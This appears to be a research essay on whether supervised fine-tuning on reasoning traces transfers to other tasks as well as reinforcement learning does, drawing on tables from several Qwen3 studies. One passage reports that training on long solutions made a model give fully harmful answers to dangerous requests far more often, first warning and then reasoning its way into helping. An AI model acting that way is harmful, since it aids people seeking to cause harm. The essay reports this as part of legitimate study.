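The proof covers a simplified transformer with one layer, in which only the final weights change during training. The labels are numbers, so the loss is squared error rather than next-token loss. For the case where the model must output a symbol as the next token, Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that transformers with large internal representations cannot copy a symbol that was absent from training. Adding one trainable parameter per attention head fixes this. The failure probably matters little for fine-tuning, because pretraining has already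 covered ordinary names and the traces themselves contain in0 and out0.

The abstract traces of Gao and colleagues have little of the variety that matters under this theorem. GSM8K was designed to avoid near-duplicates, so most of its story templates have only one example. Replacing the numbers with symbols removes one source of surface detail but still leaves each story with a single set of names and objects. Pretraining may make up for much of this, since a pretrained model has already seen many examples of different people giving each other different things.

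### Longer training

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* tracks transfer during a long training run. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, which had no earlier instruction tuning, on 20,480 mathematics problems with solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The solutions contain long stretches of trial and error and run to as many as 16,384 tokens. The researchers kept only those with correct final answers.

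They then tested the model on mathematics (MATH500), programming (LiveCodeBench), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) and instructions that a program can check (IFEval). The table gives average percentages over three runs, and its last column gives the average length of the science answers.

| Passes through the data | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | Tokens per science answer |
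|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| ¼ | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 1 | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 2 | 93.4 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 4 | 94.9 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

In the main run, the LiveCodeBench score rose from 37.5% to 55.1% and the GPQA-Diamond score from 44.1% to 63.3%. The paper also gives 41.8% as the starting score for GPQA-Diamond, but the gain is large either way.

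Every score fell at first. After a quarter of a pass through the training data, the model wrote extremely long answers, many of which probably hit the 32,768-token limit before reaching a conclusion. It had learned to match the length of the training solutions before it could use their methods. One published answer from half a pass in repeatedly describes its approach as hopeless but never changes to a simpler one. By the eighth pass, the model solves the same problem two ways, finds that the results disagree, and corrects the faulty step.

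How well SFT appears to work therefore depends on when the model is tested. After one pass, the model was better at mathematics but worse at following instructions than before training. With a learning rate one fifth as large, one pass also lowered its LiveCodeBench score, to 34.4%.

Gao and colleagues stopped SFT after two passes over the training data, possibly before their models had finished learning. But their traces are far shorter and easier to imitate, so training on them may not cause the same early dip.

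### Repetition and overfitting

A second experiment fixed training at 640 updates of 32 solutions each. One model was trained on 20,000 solutions once, and another was trained on 2,500 solutions eight times. The model trained on fewer solutions scored higher on GPQA-Diamond (59.9% against 46.8%), LiveCodeBench (51.7% against 45.4%) and the AIME 2024 mathematics competition (61.7% against 48.0%).

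This is hard to reconcile with a simple memorisation account, in which repeating the same texts should make a model more dependent on them and worse at everything else. The researchers did not measure memorisation, so the second model may well have memorised more, but it still improved at science and programming. Similarly, the models that memorised Knights and Knaves puzzles also got better at new ones.

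Variety still helped. Eight passes through all 20,000 solutions, with the same number of updates but larger batches, gave 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond. A single long solution also contains variety, since it can show a model many times how to check a result or abandon an approach. An abstract trace with two formulas gives the model much less to learn on each repetition.

Overfitting did appear when the researchers made training more aggressive:

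- Sixteen passes with the usual gradual reduction in the learning rate did no harm.
- Sixteen passes at a constant rate lowered some of the scores outside mathematics late in training.
- Doubling that constant rate lowered scores broadly, *including* those in mathematics, and answers grew longer again.

In the worst case of overfitting, performance therefore declined on both familiar and unfamiliar material, whereas the memorisation account predicts a decline only on unfamiliar material.

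### What the traces contain

The same researchers trained the model on other kinds of solutions, keeping the loss and schedule the same. The short solutions in the table are the final summaries of the long ones, without the trial and error. The human-written solutions answer the same questions but vary in quality, and some skip steps. Countdown is an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

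| Training data for Qwen3-14B-Base | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Long solutions | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Short solutions | 82.4 | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Human-written solutions | 74.8 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long solutions | 91.5 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

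Only the human-written solutions lowered every score. The paper attributes this to their quality, but their origin may also matter. A model of the same family wrote the short solutions, so their style was probably closer to what Qwen3-14B-Base would have written. Shenfeld and colleagues found that such closeness protects a model's other skills. The comparison cannot separate the two explanations, but under either one, whether the same loss helps or harms the model depends on the training text.

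The Countdown result is the best evidence here that SFT can teach a procedure independently of its setting. The game involves no geometry, algebra or stories, yet training on it raised the AIME score from 14.7% to 41.7%. Training on short solutions to actual mathematics problems raised it to only 17.0%. The model must have carried over mostly the procedure of trying, checking and backtracking. The training may have brought out a procedure Qwen3 had already learned in pretraining. InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker model, gained less than one point on MATH500 from the same data.

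The habit also carried over to dangerous requests, where it made the model less safe. Before training, the 14B model gave fully harmful answers to 20.0% of a set of these requests. This rose to 23.3% after training on short solutions and to 53.7% after training on long ones. The model often began with a warning, then produced reasoning that justified helping, and helped.

Li and colleagues found a case where a habit learned from the traces made models worse at mathematics itself. To find out why DeepSeek-R1's solutions were worse training data than gpt-oss-120b's, they had another model label every step. A third of DeepSeek-R1's steps proposed a new approach, compared with 22.5% of gpt-oss-120b's, and DeepSeek-R1 often made one proposal after another with no work in between. Models trained on its solutions picked up this habit and sometimes returned to ideas they had already ruled out.

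Training Qwen3-8B on the half of the DeepSeek-R1 solutions that least often used words such as "Perhaps" and "Alternatively" raised its average over five mathematics tests from 57.4% to 59.6%. Training on the other half lowered it to 56.2%. Length was not the problem, because removing the longest fifth of the solutions lowered the average to 54.5%.

These results support part of what Gao and colleagues say, because a model trained with SFT learns the style of the training text as well as its content. But the objective was the same for both sources, and only the choice of solutions differed. Longer training did not close the gap between the two sources, so stopping too early cannot explain every failure of SFT. The better solutions were also harder for the models to predict, which suggests that training on text similar to a model's own is not always an advantage.

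### Small models

*AbstRaL* focuses on small models, and *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* found that size matters a great deal. It trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the same long solutions. The table shows results for the two smallest models, along with the results of training on short solutions.

| | 1.7B: before | 1.7B: long | 1.7B: short | 4B: before | 4B: long | 4B: short |
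|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 58.9 | 56.2 | 59.5 | 70.8 | 86.2 | 74.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 11.0 | 30.7 | 11.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 9.1 | 7.0 | 8.6 | 20.6 | 24.4 | 22.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 14.3 | 9.4 | 27.1 | 14.6 | 37.9 | 38.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 22.0 | 33.7 | 35.6 | 35.5 | 64.8 | 59.0 |
| Tokens per science answer | 3,800 | 28,200 | 1,800 | 12,700 | 18,800 | 2,300 |

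The 1.7B model copied the length of the solutions but did not learn to solve the problems. In one answer, it found the right candidates early, then wrote dozens of times that it should check 17, 53 and 71, until it ran out of tokens. The 4B model also remained long-winded, with science answers twice as long as the 14B model's, but it improved on all five tests.

GPQA-Diamond has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. Both models started well below that, presumably because many of their answers were unfinished or unreadable. After training on short solutions, the 1.7B model gained 13 points to reach 27.1%, about what it would score if it had learned to finish its answers and then guessed. It seems to have learned the format but not the strategy, so a gain in accuracy can be misleading when format errors are common.

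The 1.7B model does not seem to have failed by memorising too much. In 11 long training solutions, the 14B model gave a higher probability than the 1.7B model to 89% of the tokens, and the gap was largest on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait". If the 1.7B model had memorised the solutions, it would have predicted those words well. But it had not learned when a solution changes direction, even in solutions it had seen eight times.

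Something similar could have happened to the 0.5B model in *AbstRaL*. It may have learned to restate conditions and put formulas in brackets, but not to plan the solution by writing a list of sub-questions. Its low accuracy after SFT is consistent with this, but frequent notation errors could also explain it.

The 7B model's result is harder to explain by size, because fine-tuning on abstract traces made that model partly lose a skill it already had, whereas the 1.7B model failed to gain one. The Qwen3 experiments mostly concern gains, because they start from base models with no instruction tuning to lose.

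### As many answers as reinforcement learning

SFT usually trains on one solution per problem, while RL trains on many. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* corrects for this difference. It trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL on about 17,400 mathematics problems, with eight answers to each, and tested the model on 12 sets of other reasoning tasks. RL raised the average score on these from 33.8% to 43.8%.

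The solutions for SFT came from either the stronger model Qwen3-14B or the RL-trained model. With one correct solution per problem, SFT reached 34.9% using Qwen3-14B's solutions and 38.7% using the RL-trained model's. The number of SFT answers was then matched to the total in RL, about 138,000.

| Training on about 138,000 answers | Average on other reasoning tasks |
|---|---|
| RL | 43.8 |
| SFT, all answers from the RL-trained model | 43.7 |
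| SFT, 90% from the RL-trained model, 10% from Qwen3-14B | 44.4 |
| SFT, half from each | 42.9 |
| SFT, 10% from the RL-trained model, 90% from Qwen3-14B | 41.3 |
| SFT, all answers from Qwen3-14B | 36.7 |

With the best data mixture, SFT matched RL. It scored 0.6 points higher, but that is about one standard error of the difference, and each figure comes from a single training run. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was half and half, and with that mixture SFT beat RL by 0.1 points.

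The larger limitation is that the successful data came from a model already trained with RL. When the answers came only from Qwen3-14B, SFT stayed seven points behind RL at the same scale. The experiment shows that SFT with the next-token loss can transfer what a model learned through RL, but not that SFT could have achieved the same result without RL.

Answer format also affects these averages. In the runs with one solution per problem, the models trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would give about 10%. The scoring program must have been unable to read most of their answers. RL led SFT on the RL-trained model's own solutions by 5.1 points, and 3.7 of those points came from MMLU-Pro and a close variant. Much of that gap may therefore reflect how the models present their answers.

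About 98,000 of the 138,000 answers were wrong, but including them still helped. Qwen3-32B graded a sample of the wrong answers and rated the steps correct or mostly correct in 91% of them. Replacing about 10,000 wrong answers with correct ones made no clear difference (43.4% against 43.7%).

The paper also reports that, for a fixed amount of computation, training on many different solutions works better than repeating fewer solutions. One version of this experiment kept every problem and varied only the number of different solutions to each. This finding seems to contradict the result in which 2,500 repeated solutions beat 20,000 new ones, but both would make sense if a model benefits from training on the same problem several times, especially with a different solution each time.

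When the training data includes different solutions to the same problem, memorising exact wording also reduces the loss less, because a model that is certain that the next word is "So" has a higher loss if some of the solutions use "Therefore".

### Rare solution methods

To explain why more answers per problem help, the researchers had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each solution. It found 138 methods, including modular arithmetic, parity arguments and invariants. A few were very common and many were rare. One answer per problem from the RL-trained model gave at least 100 examples each of 101 methods, and eight answers per problem raised that to 132 methods.

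On MMLU-Pro, a model trained without the rarest methods used rare methods 455 times, and 40 of those uses led to a correct answer. A model trained on the full data used them 550 times, and 108 led to a correct answer. This shows that rare examples affect which methods a model uses. The paper does not give the two models' overall accuracy, so the effect on general reasoning is less certain.

A theorem in the same paper may explain this. In its setting, each question type has K correct methods, each with its own cue among the words of the question. One method is common in the SFT data and the others are rare. The test questions contain the cue for a single method, mixed with filler words.

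- After RL, the chance of error is at most of order 1/K³, whichever methods the test requires.
- After SFT, the same holds for methods that make up at least 1/log K of the training answers.
- For methods that make up at most 1/K of the answers, the SFT model is right no more than half the time.

In the last case, the model splits its attention evenly between the cue and the filler words. Gao and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which the context skews the answer. But here the method's rarity causes the failure, since the model learns to pick out the cues of common methods when trained with the same loss.

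The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The model has a single attention layer and takes one training step. It starts with the correct answer for each cue, so it only has to learn where to attend. The theorem also assumes that RL reinforces every correct method at once, whereas in practice RL can reinforce only the methods that the model samples.

The condition for SFT to succeed is also demanding. Shares of the data cannot add up to more than 1, so at most log K methods can each have a share of 1/log K. With 100 methods, at most four can have the required share of about 22%. The theorem therefore cannot show that SFT matches RL on *all* methods. Collecting more answers from the same source does not raise a method's expected share, although it makes a rare method more likely to appear at all.

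Klypa and Cherednichenko also think SFT is narrow partly because it learns too little from rare patterns, but they change the loss instead of the data. In one setting, part of their method multiplies a token's usual gradient by (1 − p) − p log p, where p is the token's probability. This factor is 1.10 when p is 0.05 and 0.10 when p is 0.95. Unlike DFT, this weighting would help a model learn from a few counterexamples to a shortcut.

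### Where SFT still falls behind

The main opposing evidence comes from Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They tested more than 20 published reasoning models and found that gains in mathematics transferred to other tasks more reliably in models trained with RL than in those trained with SFT. They also ran a controlled comparison, because the published models differed in many other ways. It used Qwen3-14B-Base, the same model as in the study of training length. In both studies, Qwen3-32B generated the SFT solutions and RL used GRPO.

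| | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Huan and colleagues** | | | | |
| Before training | 13.0 | 42.6 | 29.7 | 69.2 |
| SFT | 52.0 | 55.9 | 21.9 | 42.3 |
| RL | 55.7 | 57.7 | 40.6 | 70.0 |
| ***Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*** | | | | |
| Before training | 14.7 | 44.1 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| SFT, one pass | 44.3 | 44.6 | 42.2 | 54.3 |
| SFT, eight passes | 66.0 | 63.3 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
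| RL | 19.7 | 51.2 | 44.0 | 65.9 |

In the first study, SFT nearly matched RL in mathematics and science but made the model worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. In the second, instruction following also got worse after one pass of SFT but recovered after eight. The second paper therefore attributes the first study's result to short training.

That is plausible, but the RL results differ even more than the SFT results. The same algorithm and base model reached 55.7% on AIME in one study and 19.7% in the other. The second paper reports that its RL run is sensitive to reward design and that it did not match total computation between SFT and RL. The comparisons are too weak to show that SFT cannot transfer (in the first paper) or that it is better than RL (in the second).

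Some of the largest losses that Huan and colleagues report may again come from answer format. On HaluEval, where a model judges whether a text contains invented information, their SFT model scored 2.3%. The second study used the test with yes-or-no answers, where guessing alone should score far above 2.3%, and its SFT model scored 72.8%. Losing the ability to give a usable answer is a real defect, but it is weak evidence about whether a model has learned to reason.

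None of these studies fine-tuned a model on traces with symbols in place of numbers. They show that the next-token loss does not prevent transfer in general, but abstract traces could still be a difficult case. The earlier chain-of-abstraction work remains the best evidence that plain SFT on such traces can transfer. The models in these SFT experiments have at most 32 billion parameters, so the results are not direct evidence about the strongest models.

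The missing experiment would need fairly few resources. It would refill each of the 6,386 abstract traces with many different names and objects, include several solutions to each problem, and continue SFT well beyond two passes, testing the model periodically. If the 7B model still wrote unfaithful formulas for new stories, the case that the SFT loss causes the failure would be much stronger.
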